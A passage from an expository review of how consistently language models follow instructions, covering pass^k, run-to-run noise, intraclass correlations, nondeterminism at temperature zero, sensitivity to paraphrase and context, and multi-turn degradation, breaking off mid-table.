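Average compliance doesn't show how often a model would comply on several runs in a row. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this for agents that handle customer-service requests. It is the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits tasks that allow another attempt. Pass^k is a better fit for an agent that issues refunds it cannot reverse.

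If a model complies with probability p, k runs all comply with probability p to the power k. Substituting the observed success rate for p gives too high an answer on average, because chance errors in the rate don't cancel when it is raised to a power. Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting combinations. If c of n runs succeed, the unbiased estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. In an invented example, a model keeps to the word limit in three of five runs. There are ten possible pairs of runs, and in three of them both runs comply, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.30. Squaring 3/5 would give 0.36.

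Miller and Wang's decomposition can be computed from pass^1 and pass^2 alone. Since pass^1 is the average of p and pass^2 is the average of p², pass^1 − pass^2 is the average of p(1 − p), which is the prediction noise. The rest of the total variance, pass^2 − (pass^1)², is the variance between tasks.

In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2% (calculated here), so GPT-4o must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others. These figures combine run-to-run noise with changes in context, because another language model played the customer and wrote new messages on each run.

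Some variation between runs is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks that required software tools, with ten identical runs of each. The final text matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons between runs. The sequence of tools was much more stable, with an average similarity of 0.87. The average for the details passed to the tools was 0.69. Models were right 90% of the time on tasks where they chose tools consistently and 61% of the time on the others, but variation in the details had no detectable relation to success. Comparing compliance scores between runs is therefore more informative than comparing the texts.

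### Retesting a model that has no memory of the test

Psychologists who repeat a questionnaire have to wait long enough that people are unlikely to remember their answers, but not so long that the people themselves are likely to have changed. With a language model, only change over time is a concern, provided that each run starts a new conversation, any memory feature is off and the service doesn't return a stored response. Under these conditions, an immediate rerun measures only sampling noise.

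A retest weeks later measures sampling noise plus any change in the model, the software that serves it or the hidden parts of its input. An evaluator needs several runs on each date to separate these. Suppose a model keeps to a word limit in nine of ten runs in March and six of ten in June. The fall of 30 points is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose the evaluator uses 100 instructions and runs each one ten times on both dates. With the invented run component of 0.045, the standard error of the change in average compliance is about 1 point, so a fall of 3 points would be unlikely to be chance (calculated here).

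Research on AI search engines shows why the immediate reruns are necessary. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, describes a 45-day study of four engines by Schulte and colleagues. Only about 34–42% of the sources cited on either of two days appeared on both. The overlap between repetitions within 24 hours was similar, so the study found little sign of change beyond the usual noise. Without those repetitions, the low overlap between days would have suggested rapid change.

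### Which intraclass correlation to use

The usual statistic for a retest is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between the objects of measurement, here the instructions. Its forms differ in which variance they include as error. In the formulas below, σ²(i) is the variance between instructions, σ²(o) is the variance between occasions that all instructions share, and σ²(e) is the remaining variance.

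| Form | Formula | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + variance within instructions) | Immediate reruns, whose numbering is arbitrary |
| ICC(2,1), agreement | σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(o) + σ²(e)) | Retests where the level of compliance matters |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(e)) | Retests where only differences between instructions matter |

The second digit means the figure describes a single score. For an average of k scores, k replaces that digit and each error variance is divided by k.

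In a hypothetical retest, a model's compliance with three instructions falls from 90%, 70% and 50% to 70%, 50% and 30%. ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, is 1 because the differences between instructions haven't changed. ICC(2,1), which measures agreement, is 0.67 because it includes the shared 20-point fall as error. They correspond to the generalizability and dependability coefficients, respectively, with occasion as the facet. An evaluator who wants to know whether the same instructions remain the hardest needs ICC(3,1), while one who has promised 90% compliance needs ICC(2,1). An ordinary correlation is less strict than either because it also ignores changes in the spread of scores. If the retest scores were 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation would still be 1, but ICC(3,1) would be 0.80.

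All three forms of the ICC estimate the same quantity for immediate reruns, because the order of the runs has no effect. None works well near the maximum score. A model with a 99% chance of complying with every prompt has an ICC of zero, because the prompts don't differ in difficulty, yet two of its runs agree 98% of the time. Evaluators should also report raw agreement or run variance.

Most published retests of language models use questionnaires. An early study, *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024), gave personality scales to seven models at two points in time and found higher agreement for Llama 3 and GPT-4o than for GPT-4 and Gemini. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each, in Chinese and in English, with every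 item as a separate request. ICC(3,1) was high for most models, and lower but still substantial for Kimi-K2. The procedure probably made the models look somewhat more consistent than they were, because when a model gave no valid answer, the software repeated the request, up to five attempts in total, and kept the first valid answer. The scores therefore leave out any run-to-run variation in whether a model gave a valid answer at the first attempt.

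Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 real survey respondents had answered two questions about vaccines. Each model made every prediction ten times at temperature 0.2. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.97 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on both questions. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Huang and Lee report the same pattern for intraclass correlations. Because the task was predicting survey answers, these values don't estimate how consistently models comply with instructions, but they show that run-to-run reliability can differ greatly between models given the same task and settings.

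They also show that agreement between runs doesn't establish accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an alpha of 0.97 on whether vaccines are safe, yet it predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree, when only 4% did. GPT-5.4-mini's low alpha on that question may partly reflect a lack of variety in its predictions. It put all 340 people in the two "agree" categories, and when predictions vary so little between respondents, even small differences between runs can lower alpha substantially.

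### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

The variation at temperature 0 described in the opening section arises because a server processes requests from many users in batches. For speed, the software divides up sums differently when the batch size changes, so numbers are added in a different order and the rounding errors change. Rounding alone would not cause the variation, because a processor that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. Users can't see the batch size, so to them the effect is random.

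Thinking Machines Lab sampled 1,000 responses to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds, which helps explain why services don't use it by default.

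Changing the batch size doesn't always change the text. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt produced the same response when run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of eight the response differed from token 58 onward.

A model's responses can differ in wording and still earn the same score. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, now old, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0. On European history, GPT-4o produced identical text in all ten runs for only 9% of questions but chose the same answer for 81%. Accuracy still differed by as much as 15 points between runs on some tasks, and longer responses were less stable. Llama 3 8B's outputs stopped varying when the researchers ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, which is consistent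 with the batching explanation.

The size of the effect also depends on numerical precision and the length of the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics test of 30 problems, but 1 point on MATH500, which has 500. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and 0.1 points on MATH500.

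Their figures on response length are more relevant to word limits. For the two models that don't produce intermediate reasoning, the typical standard deviation of a response's length under BF16 ranged from 8 to 211 tokens, depending on the model and test. Differences of that size could easily put a summary over a 100-word limit. But the researchers deliberately changed the hardware, and the questions were about mathematics and programming, so these figures don't show how often summaries would exceed the limit on a single service.

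### Changes between occasions

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Lin warns that these updates can make a study impossible to replicate, and asks researchers to record the model version and the date of every query. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues, who tracked ChatGPT's models in 2023, found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had changed over time under the same model name.

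Changes such as a new model version or different server software belong to a separate facet, occasion, and evaluators shouldn't count them as run-to-run noise. Runs are independent draws, but each of these changes affects every prompt sent after it. Occasions are therefore crossed with instructions, and more runs on the same day don't average out their effect.

Scores can change from day to day even when the model stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dating the Model* that providers often insert the current date into the system prompt, where users can't see it, so repeating a request on another day changes the model's input. They gave a fixed version of GPT-5.1 three multiple-choice tests twice a day for a week, at temperature 0. Scores from the same day were always identical, but scores from different days varied by up to 4 points. Checking reliability with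 a second run on the same day would have missed this variation.

Other conditions at OpenAI could also have changed during that week. Stronger evidence that the date itself matters comes from nine models with published weights. For these, the researchers varied only the date, using every day of 2024. The gap between the best and worst dates reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics. No date was consistently better than another across models or tests, so the date acted as noise.

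However, the gap between the highest and lowest scores over a year of dates overstates the usual effect of changing the date. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average score, compared with 0.61% across batch sizes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend either removing the date from the prompt or using a fixed date and reporting it.

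A retest can measure drift only if the prompts stay the same. Shao and colleagues used one version of their instructions in April 2026 and a reworded version in June, and they acknowledge that differences between the two sets of results may reflect both wording and time. Repeating some of the April prompts in June would have separated the two effects.

### Reruns cannot show the effect of wording or context

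The main objection to prioritizing reruns, raised in the previous section, is that they keep the wording and context fixed, so their agreement overstates reliability for users who write their own prompts. A model that always follows one phrasing of a word limit and ignores every other would have a pass^k of 100% for any k on prompts that use that phrasing. Wang's framework allows evaluators to change details such as prompt formatting between runs and count the resulting variation as prediction noise. This includes the effect of formatting in the total but again mixes it with sampling noise.

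Defenders of reruns accept all this but reply that researchers can't interpret a wording effect without knowing how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three identical runs of GPT-5 all had success rates close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. If the researchers had reworded the prompt each time, they might have mistaken those ten changes for effects of wording.

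This reply justifies measuring run-to-run noise in every study, but not spending most of the budget on it. With the invented components, replacing ten runs of one prompt with two runs of each of five wordings raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.56 to 0.71 (calculated here). The second run of each wording still provides the baseline.

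## The case for many wordings: sensitivity to paraphrase

Because IFEval words each requirement only once, a failure may be due to the requirement or to its phrasing, and rerunning the same prompt can't show which. Advocates of testing many wordings conclude that a score from one wording reflects the wording as much as the model. People write their own prompts, so a score that depends on the benchmark's arbitrary choice of phrasing is a poor guide to the results they will get.

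The argument is strongest for benchmarks that put every question into the same template. If that template suits one model better than another, it helps that model across the whole test, however many questions there are, just as a single system prompt can. The relative error for ranking models then includes a term σ²(mw)/n_w, where m stands for models, w for templates and n_w for the number of templates. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) show that error bars that ignore such design choices miss the true score more often as the number of questions grows, because the bars narrow while the ignored error stays the same size.

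### From formatting to multi-prompt evaluation

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, describes two early studies that brought the problem to wide attention. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that small changes to the format of prompts containing worked examples could change accuracy by as much as 76 points on some tasks. The formats that suited one open-source model often did not suit another. Mizrahi and colleagues then compared models under many templates for the same task. They found that rankings under different templates correlated only weakly or moderately, and proposed comparing models by summary figures such as the average over templates.

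The 76 points are the gap between the best and worst of many formats, on the most affected task, for models that are now old. A gap of this kind can only grow as researchers try more formats, so it doesn't show what a typical change does. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, typical changes have little effect on the total score. Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% under four prompts and attributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score to prompt wording. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open-source models on MMLU with 100 templates each, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. On individual subjects, of which the test has 57, most models' scores typically varied by about 10 points between the best template and the worst. Averaging over subjects cancels out much of this variation, but that doesn't help someone who uses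 a model for only one subject.

### What Brittlebench measured

The broadest recent test is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), first posted in March and revised in October. It applies 15 kinds of change to the questions of eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. In the other two, models write program code (HumanEval) or answer school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

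The changes form four groups. Word-level changes add typos, delete minor words such as "of", insert spaces, or split and merge words. Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. The fourth group is paraphrases, for which GPT-4o rewrote each question in three ways, by replacing words, by changing the sentence structure and without any set rule. A language model checked 2,400 of the riskiest word-level changes and judged that 99.8% kept all the information needed for the answer. It agreed with human experts on 94% of the cases both had labelled.

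The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
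| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For seven of the eight models, paraphrasing hurt scores far less than typos or padding did. The two Llama 3.1 models scored 2 to 3 points higher on paraphrased questions. The word-level test was harsh, since its default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, and few users make that many. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing had a mild effect either because models may cope well with rewording in general or because GPT-4o's rewriting may have made the questions more uniform and so easier. If the second explanation is right, paraphrases written by people would lower scores more.

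GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, is the exception and lost about 5 points under all three kinds of paraphrase. But it also lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by just 0.2 points. Nearly every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, so the rewording itself may explain only a small part of the loss. Some other difference between the original run and the later ones could have contributed, and a second run of the original questions would have helped to rule that out.

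Some of the largest losses have little to do with misreading a request. Qwen 3 32B solved 37% of the original HumanEval problems but under 1% after word-level changes, because it copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. Step-by-step reasoning barely improved robustness. On three word-level changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose weights are public) in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Rank correlations with the original order averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase. For comparison, swapping two separate pairs of adjacent models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.89 (calculated here). Padding with line breaks disturbed the order much more, with a correlation of 0.63.

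### Run noise inside the prompt component

Besides averages, Romanou and colleagues report how much of each model's variance comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 if the answer to question D under change P is correct and 0 otherwise. They split its variance into two terms:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the variance between questions, after averaging over all versions of each. The second is the variance between versions of the same question. Their brittleness score is the second term's share of the total. It is roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

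These shares overstate the effect of the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge, because they ran each version only once. With several runs R of every version, the second term would itself split in two:

E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_D,P[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The first part comes from the prompt, and the second is run-to-run noise. Romanou and colleagues treat the noise as negligible when the software always picks the most likely token, but they can't estimate it, so they call their prompt component an upper bound.

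The overstatement could be large. Model B from the opening section has a 60% chance of complying with any instruction on any run, however it is worded, yet its brittleness score would be close to 100%. The invented variance components from earlier sections give a less extreme case. With one context and one run per wording, the variance within instructions is 0.020 + 0.008 + 0.045 = 0.073, or 49% of the total of 0.148. Without the run component of 0.045, the share due to wording is 19%. A reported share of about half is therefore compatible with a much smaller effect of the prompt. The researchers used a temperature of 0 for Claude Opus 4.5, which reduces the noise. But it can also inflate the brittleness score, because a trivial change to the prompt can then reverse a nearly even choice between two answers.

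The half also covers all 15 kinds of change, including typos and padding, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of paraphrase alone. The average losses from paraphrasing are small, but individual answers may still have changed, because the average stays the same if a rewording makes as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. Nearly all these tasks require a correct answer, so any conclusion about compliance with a word limit is an inference.

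### Rewording instructions that a program can check

Direct evidence on compliance is newer. Dong and colleagues' IFEval++ varies the prompts in IFEval. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolate the effect of wording more strictly. They wrote 100 short factual requests, each with a target answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and stated the target in different ways while keeping the request, the settings and the word-counting program the same. They tested 13 models, running every prompt three times. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers were about three words long whatever the target.

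The table combines three of their tests. Each change is relative to the first wording's score in the same test. That score was 49% or 50% in the two tests with eleven models and 55% in the test with nine.

| Wording (N is the target) | Models | Compliance | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 11 | 49.5% | – |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 11 | 50.1% | +0.7 |
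| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 11 | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 11 | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 11 | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 11 | 36.9% | −12.2 |
| Use no word count except N | 11 | 18.7% | −30.5 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 9 | 48.2% | −6.7 |
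| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 9 | 36.7% | −18.2 |

The double negative in the second row did no harm, so negative phrasing alone doesn't seem to confuse the models. Ordinary phrasing can fail too, since the last wording is normal English and lowered the score by 18 points. Five people judged most of these wordings, and all five took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, so ambiguity to human readers can't explain the results. Scoring artefacts may account for some of the sensitivity on other benchmarks, but they are an unlikely cause here, since fewer than 0.4% of responses opened with a phrase such as "Here is" that would add to the count.

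Unlike Brittlebench, this study also has a baseline for sampling noise. Zhan and colleagues collected the first wording twice with the same eleven models, and no model's compliance differed by more than 2.7 points between the two collections (calculated here from their results for each model). Sampling noise is therefore far too small to produce drops of 20 or 30 points. But in the test with nine models, DeepSeek Chat complied with that wording 49% of the time, compared with 36% and 34% in the two earlier collections, perhaps because the provider had changed the model behind the name. Wordings therefore need to be compared within one session.

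The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 met the target 81% of the time with the plain wording and 83% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". With the ordinary sentence in the last row, it fell to 36% and dropped from first place to fifth of nine, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 60%. This interaction between model and wording is the variance component that changes rankings. Switching from the plain wording to "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24% of the model pairs whose scores differed under both wordings.

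Sensitivity also depends on the requirement. When asked for 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89% of the time with the positive wording and 81% with the "avoid" wording, a loss of 9 points. For using a given keyword exactly once, the loss was 33 points. For strict JSON output, compliance was higher with the "avoid" wording (21%) than with the positive one (13%). A limit of 100 words is more like the range than the exact count, because many lengths satisfy it, so its compliance rate is probably less sensitive to phrasing than the table suggests.

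Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, offer some evidence that studies of accuracy understate how much wording affects compliance. They asked Qwen3.5 models either to do a familiar task or to do something contrary, such as reporting the opposite of a text's sentiment, with three wordings of each request. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the normal task was 94%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across wordings. When told to give the opposite label, it failed to do so on 57% of the texts it could classify correctly, with a standard deviation of 47 points across wordings. The 27-billion-parameter model failed on 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

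The comparison isn't quite fair, because some wordings of the contrary instructions spell out the steps to take and others don't, so they differ in more than phrasing. The models also always picked the most likely token, which can exaggerate the effect of a change in wording. Still, the pattern fits a simple explanation, that wording matters most when a model is only partly able to follow an instruction.

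### Estimating the spread without running every combination

Testing 100 wordings on every question multiplies the cost by 100. Maia Polo and colleagues designed a method called PromptEval to avoid this. It estimates how a model's score varies over a given list of templates from a small fraction of the possible calls. In its simplest version, the probability that template i and question j produce a correct answer is

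P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

where θ_i measures how well the template works and β_j how hard the question is. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of pupils. In an invented example, a template with θ = 1 succeeds 69% of the time on a question with β = 0.2 and 27% of the time on one with β = 2.

The evaluator first draws a balanced sample of pairs, so that every template is paired with about the same number of questions and every question with about the same number of templates. A logistic regression on the results estimates θ and β. The formula then predicts the result for each pair that the evaluator didn't run, and each template's score is the average of its observed and predicted results. The median score represents a typical prompt, the 5th percentile what an unskilled user might get, and the 95th percentile what an expert might achieve.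 More elaborate versions add a numerical description of each template's text, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

On MMLU, the method gave accurate estimates for 100 templates with as many calls as two ordinary evaluations. For individual tasks, 200 calls were usually enough to estimate the median, but the extremes needed more. The simple formula is limited for instruction following because it gives each template one level of quality for all questions. It can't represent a wording that helps with JSON and hurts with keywords, as in Zhan and colleagues' results, so an evaluator would have to fit each type of instruction separately. The method also needs templates that apply to every item, whereas a paraphrase of an IFEval prompt applies only to that prompt.

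Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, estimate how many randomly chosen versions of the prompts an evaluator needs. Their default tolerance requires the sample average to be within 1 percentage point of the average over all acceptable versions with at least 90% probability, and they set a similar condition for the variance. They run one inexpensive reference model on 100 random versions and treat the result as the truth. They then draw subsets of each size from these 100 and measure how far the subsets deviate from the full set. The evaluator tests every model on the smallest number of versions at which all but the most extreme subsets stay within the tolerance.

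The required number of versions grows with the square of the spread in scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across versions, about 3 versions are enough to estimate the average this closely, but a standard deviation of 3 points requires about 25 (calculated here, assuming a normal distribution). Lior and colleagues found that the number depended on both the benchmark and the model. A small Llama model needed at least as many versions as a much larger one, so it could be used to choose a cautious number with less computation. For five leading models of the time, the ranges of scores often overlapped so much that a well-chosen prompt could support almost any ranking.

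Neither method separates the effect of wording from sampling noise unless the evaluator also repeats some prompts. Both also need someone else to define the list or space of versions. Lior and colleagues treat all versions as equally likely, but users are not equally likely to write "Answer using exactly 8 words" and "Use no word count except 8", so an average that weights them equally reflects the list more than what any group of users would write.

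### Why equivalent wordings give different results

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation based on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes from a prompt layer by layer. If h₀ and h₁ represent two prompts with the same meaning, the difference in the log probability of the next token y is approximately bounded:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

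The first factor on the right measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the representation, and the second is the distance between the two prompts' representations. If a model recognised the prompts as equivalent, we might expect this distance to shrink. In Llama 3.2 3B, it instead grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. A high bound allows a large difference in output but doesn't prove that there is one. Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell, roughly as one would expect, since the later layers then receive more similar input. Their models were also small and old, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the explanation remains tentative for current models.

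Paraphrase may not be the most disruptive change that leaves a request's meaning intact. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, described scheduling problems in words and had 13 models produce timetables that a program could check against every constraint. They separately varied the phrasing, the theme of the story and the order of the constraints. Reordering had the clearest effect beyond the variation between random versions of the same kind of change, though they didn't measure run-to-run noise separately. Reordering changes what comes before and after each constraint but not its wording, so a study that varied only phrasing would have missed the effect.

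## The case for testing in context: system prompts, competing instructions and conversations

Reordering constraints, as Sharma and Sharma did, is only one way to change an instruction's context. In real use, the operator's system prompt, attached documents, other requirements and earlier conversation also vary. A benchmark that tests each instruction alone, under one default system prompt, can't show whether a model would still follow the instruction if these changed.

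Testing more isolated prompts can't reduce the error that arises because context affects some models more than others. The case for testing in context therefore depends on how large these differences between models are, and in conversations they can be very large.

### Four kinds of context

A model may exceed a 100-word limit for reasons unrelated to the limit's wording. The system prompt may call for thorough, friendly answers. The user may also want three headings, two quotations and no commas. The limit may come before or after an 80-page report. Or the conversation may already contain two 250-word drafts, which the model edits instead of starting again. Context therefore includes the system prompt, the number of simultaneous instructions, the length of the input, the instruction's position in it, and the conversation history.

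An evaluator can write system prompts, extra rules and documents in advance and combine them with every instruction, as IFEval++ does when it assigns the model a persona. Conversation history is harder to control because it includes the model's own replies, so two models rarely have the same input by the fifth turn. Whether a change in the model's behavior across contexts counts as error depends on which contexts the evaluator treats as interchangeable.

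### The number of rules and where they stand

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. Eliav presented the rules in four formats (a Markdown list, plain text, prose and a table), placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message, and ran 20 trials of each combination.

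The table shows the percentage of responses that satisfied every rule, averaged over formats and placements.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

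A longer list gives a model more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each of 40 rules as reliably as each of 10, and failures were independent, it would have satisfied all 40 about 77% of the time (calculated here). It actually did so 24% of the time, so adding rules also seems to have made the model less likely to follow each one. One cause may be the fixed word count, since every required word uses up part of it.

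No format or placement prevented the collapse at 80 rules. An all-or-nothing score hides smaller differences when nearly every response fails, so Eliav also reports the share of individual rules each model followed. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised this share by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. This changed the gap between the two models by about 15 points (calculated here). Format had a smaller effect than placement in four of the five models.

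Because Eliav tested every model with every combination, we can estimate the average effects of rule count, format and placement, and how much they differ between models. The 20 trials also show how much scores vary within a combination. This variation is run-to-run noise if every trial used the same rules, but it also includes differences between sets of rules if each trial drew new words from the pool. We can't estimate a paraphrase component, because each rule keeps the same wording apart from its format. Two placements are also too few to show how much compliance would vary across placements in general.

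Coding agents read rules from the system prompt and the user's message, but also from project files (standing instructions kept with the code), tool descriptions and descriptions of reusable skills. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested which rule a model follows when rules in two of these places conflict. They put one rule in one place and an incompatible rule in another, then repeated the test with the rules swapped. Without the swap, a model's tendency to follow one rule over the other could have been mistaken for an effect of location. Across nine models, rules in the system prompt, the user's message and the project file prevailed about equally often. Rules in tool descriptions prevailed less often, and rules in skill descriptions least often. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models showed exactly this order.

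Their main test gave 12 models 60 multi-turn coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the same places. The models followed 83% of the rules in tool descriptions and 74% of those in system prompts. This is consistent with the conflict experiment, because a rule may be easy to follow until another rule conflicts with it. The result doesn't show that tool descriptions are a better place for rules, because the researchers didn't swap rules between places in this test and the tool descriptions may have held easier ones.

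A model may also comply with a rule by coincidence, doing what it would have done anyway. Benchmarks that never remove the rule count these cases as compliance. To find them, Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rule to see what models did by default. On rules they classed as contrary to these defaults, all 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower than on the full set.

They also ran every task three times. A single round had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 for distinguishing models and 0.60 for distinguishing combinations of model and task. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.89 and 0.82 for the average of three rounds (calculated here). The tasks and the placement of the rules stayed the same, so these figures don't measure variation between contexts.

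### Length and position

Eliav's second experiment tested how well models could find facts in invented reference texts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall was nearly perfect up to 64,000 tokens, then fell by an amount that depended on the model and format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. The experiment didn't test instruction following, but a model that can't find a rule in a long document can follow it only by chance.

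The experiment also shows why each instruction should appear in every context. Most questions were new at each length, and on these Gemini Flash seemed to improve from 90% to 100% with the Markdown format when the text doubled to 512,000 tokens. Eliav also repeated 20 questions unchanged at every length, and the model showed no such improvement on those, so the apparent gain came from the choice of questions.

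### Requests revealed over several turns

The largest context effects come from conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into "shards", short pieces that together contain the same information. For example, one original problem gives the rate at which Jay makes snowballs, the rate at which they melt and the number he wants, and asks how long he will need. The first shard asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and the others supply the details.

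The main experiment compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the model receives the original request in one message.
- **Concatenated:** it receives all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** it receives at most one shard per turn from GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user, chooses the next shard and rephrases it to fit the conversation.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six types of task. They ran each request ten times in each condition at temperature 1, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores were on average 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full one. Most of the tasks require a correct answer, such as a working program or database query, so the drop is mainly a loss of accuracy.

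The concatenated condition presents all the shards at once, which isolates the effect of rewording from that of gradual disclosure. Models kept 95.1% of their full score in this condition, so rewording accounts for a loss of about 5% and gradual disclosure for most of the rest of the drop. The loss from rewording is small partly because Laban and Hayashi had discarded requests whose concatenated version scored below 80% of the original in preliminary runs. The simulated user also does some further rewording in the sharded condition, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

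Gradual disclosure also affects models very differently. The table shows five of the 15 models on a task of writing commands for software tools, where the differences were especially large.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 |
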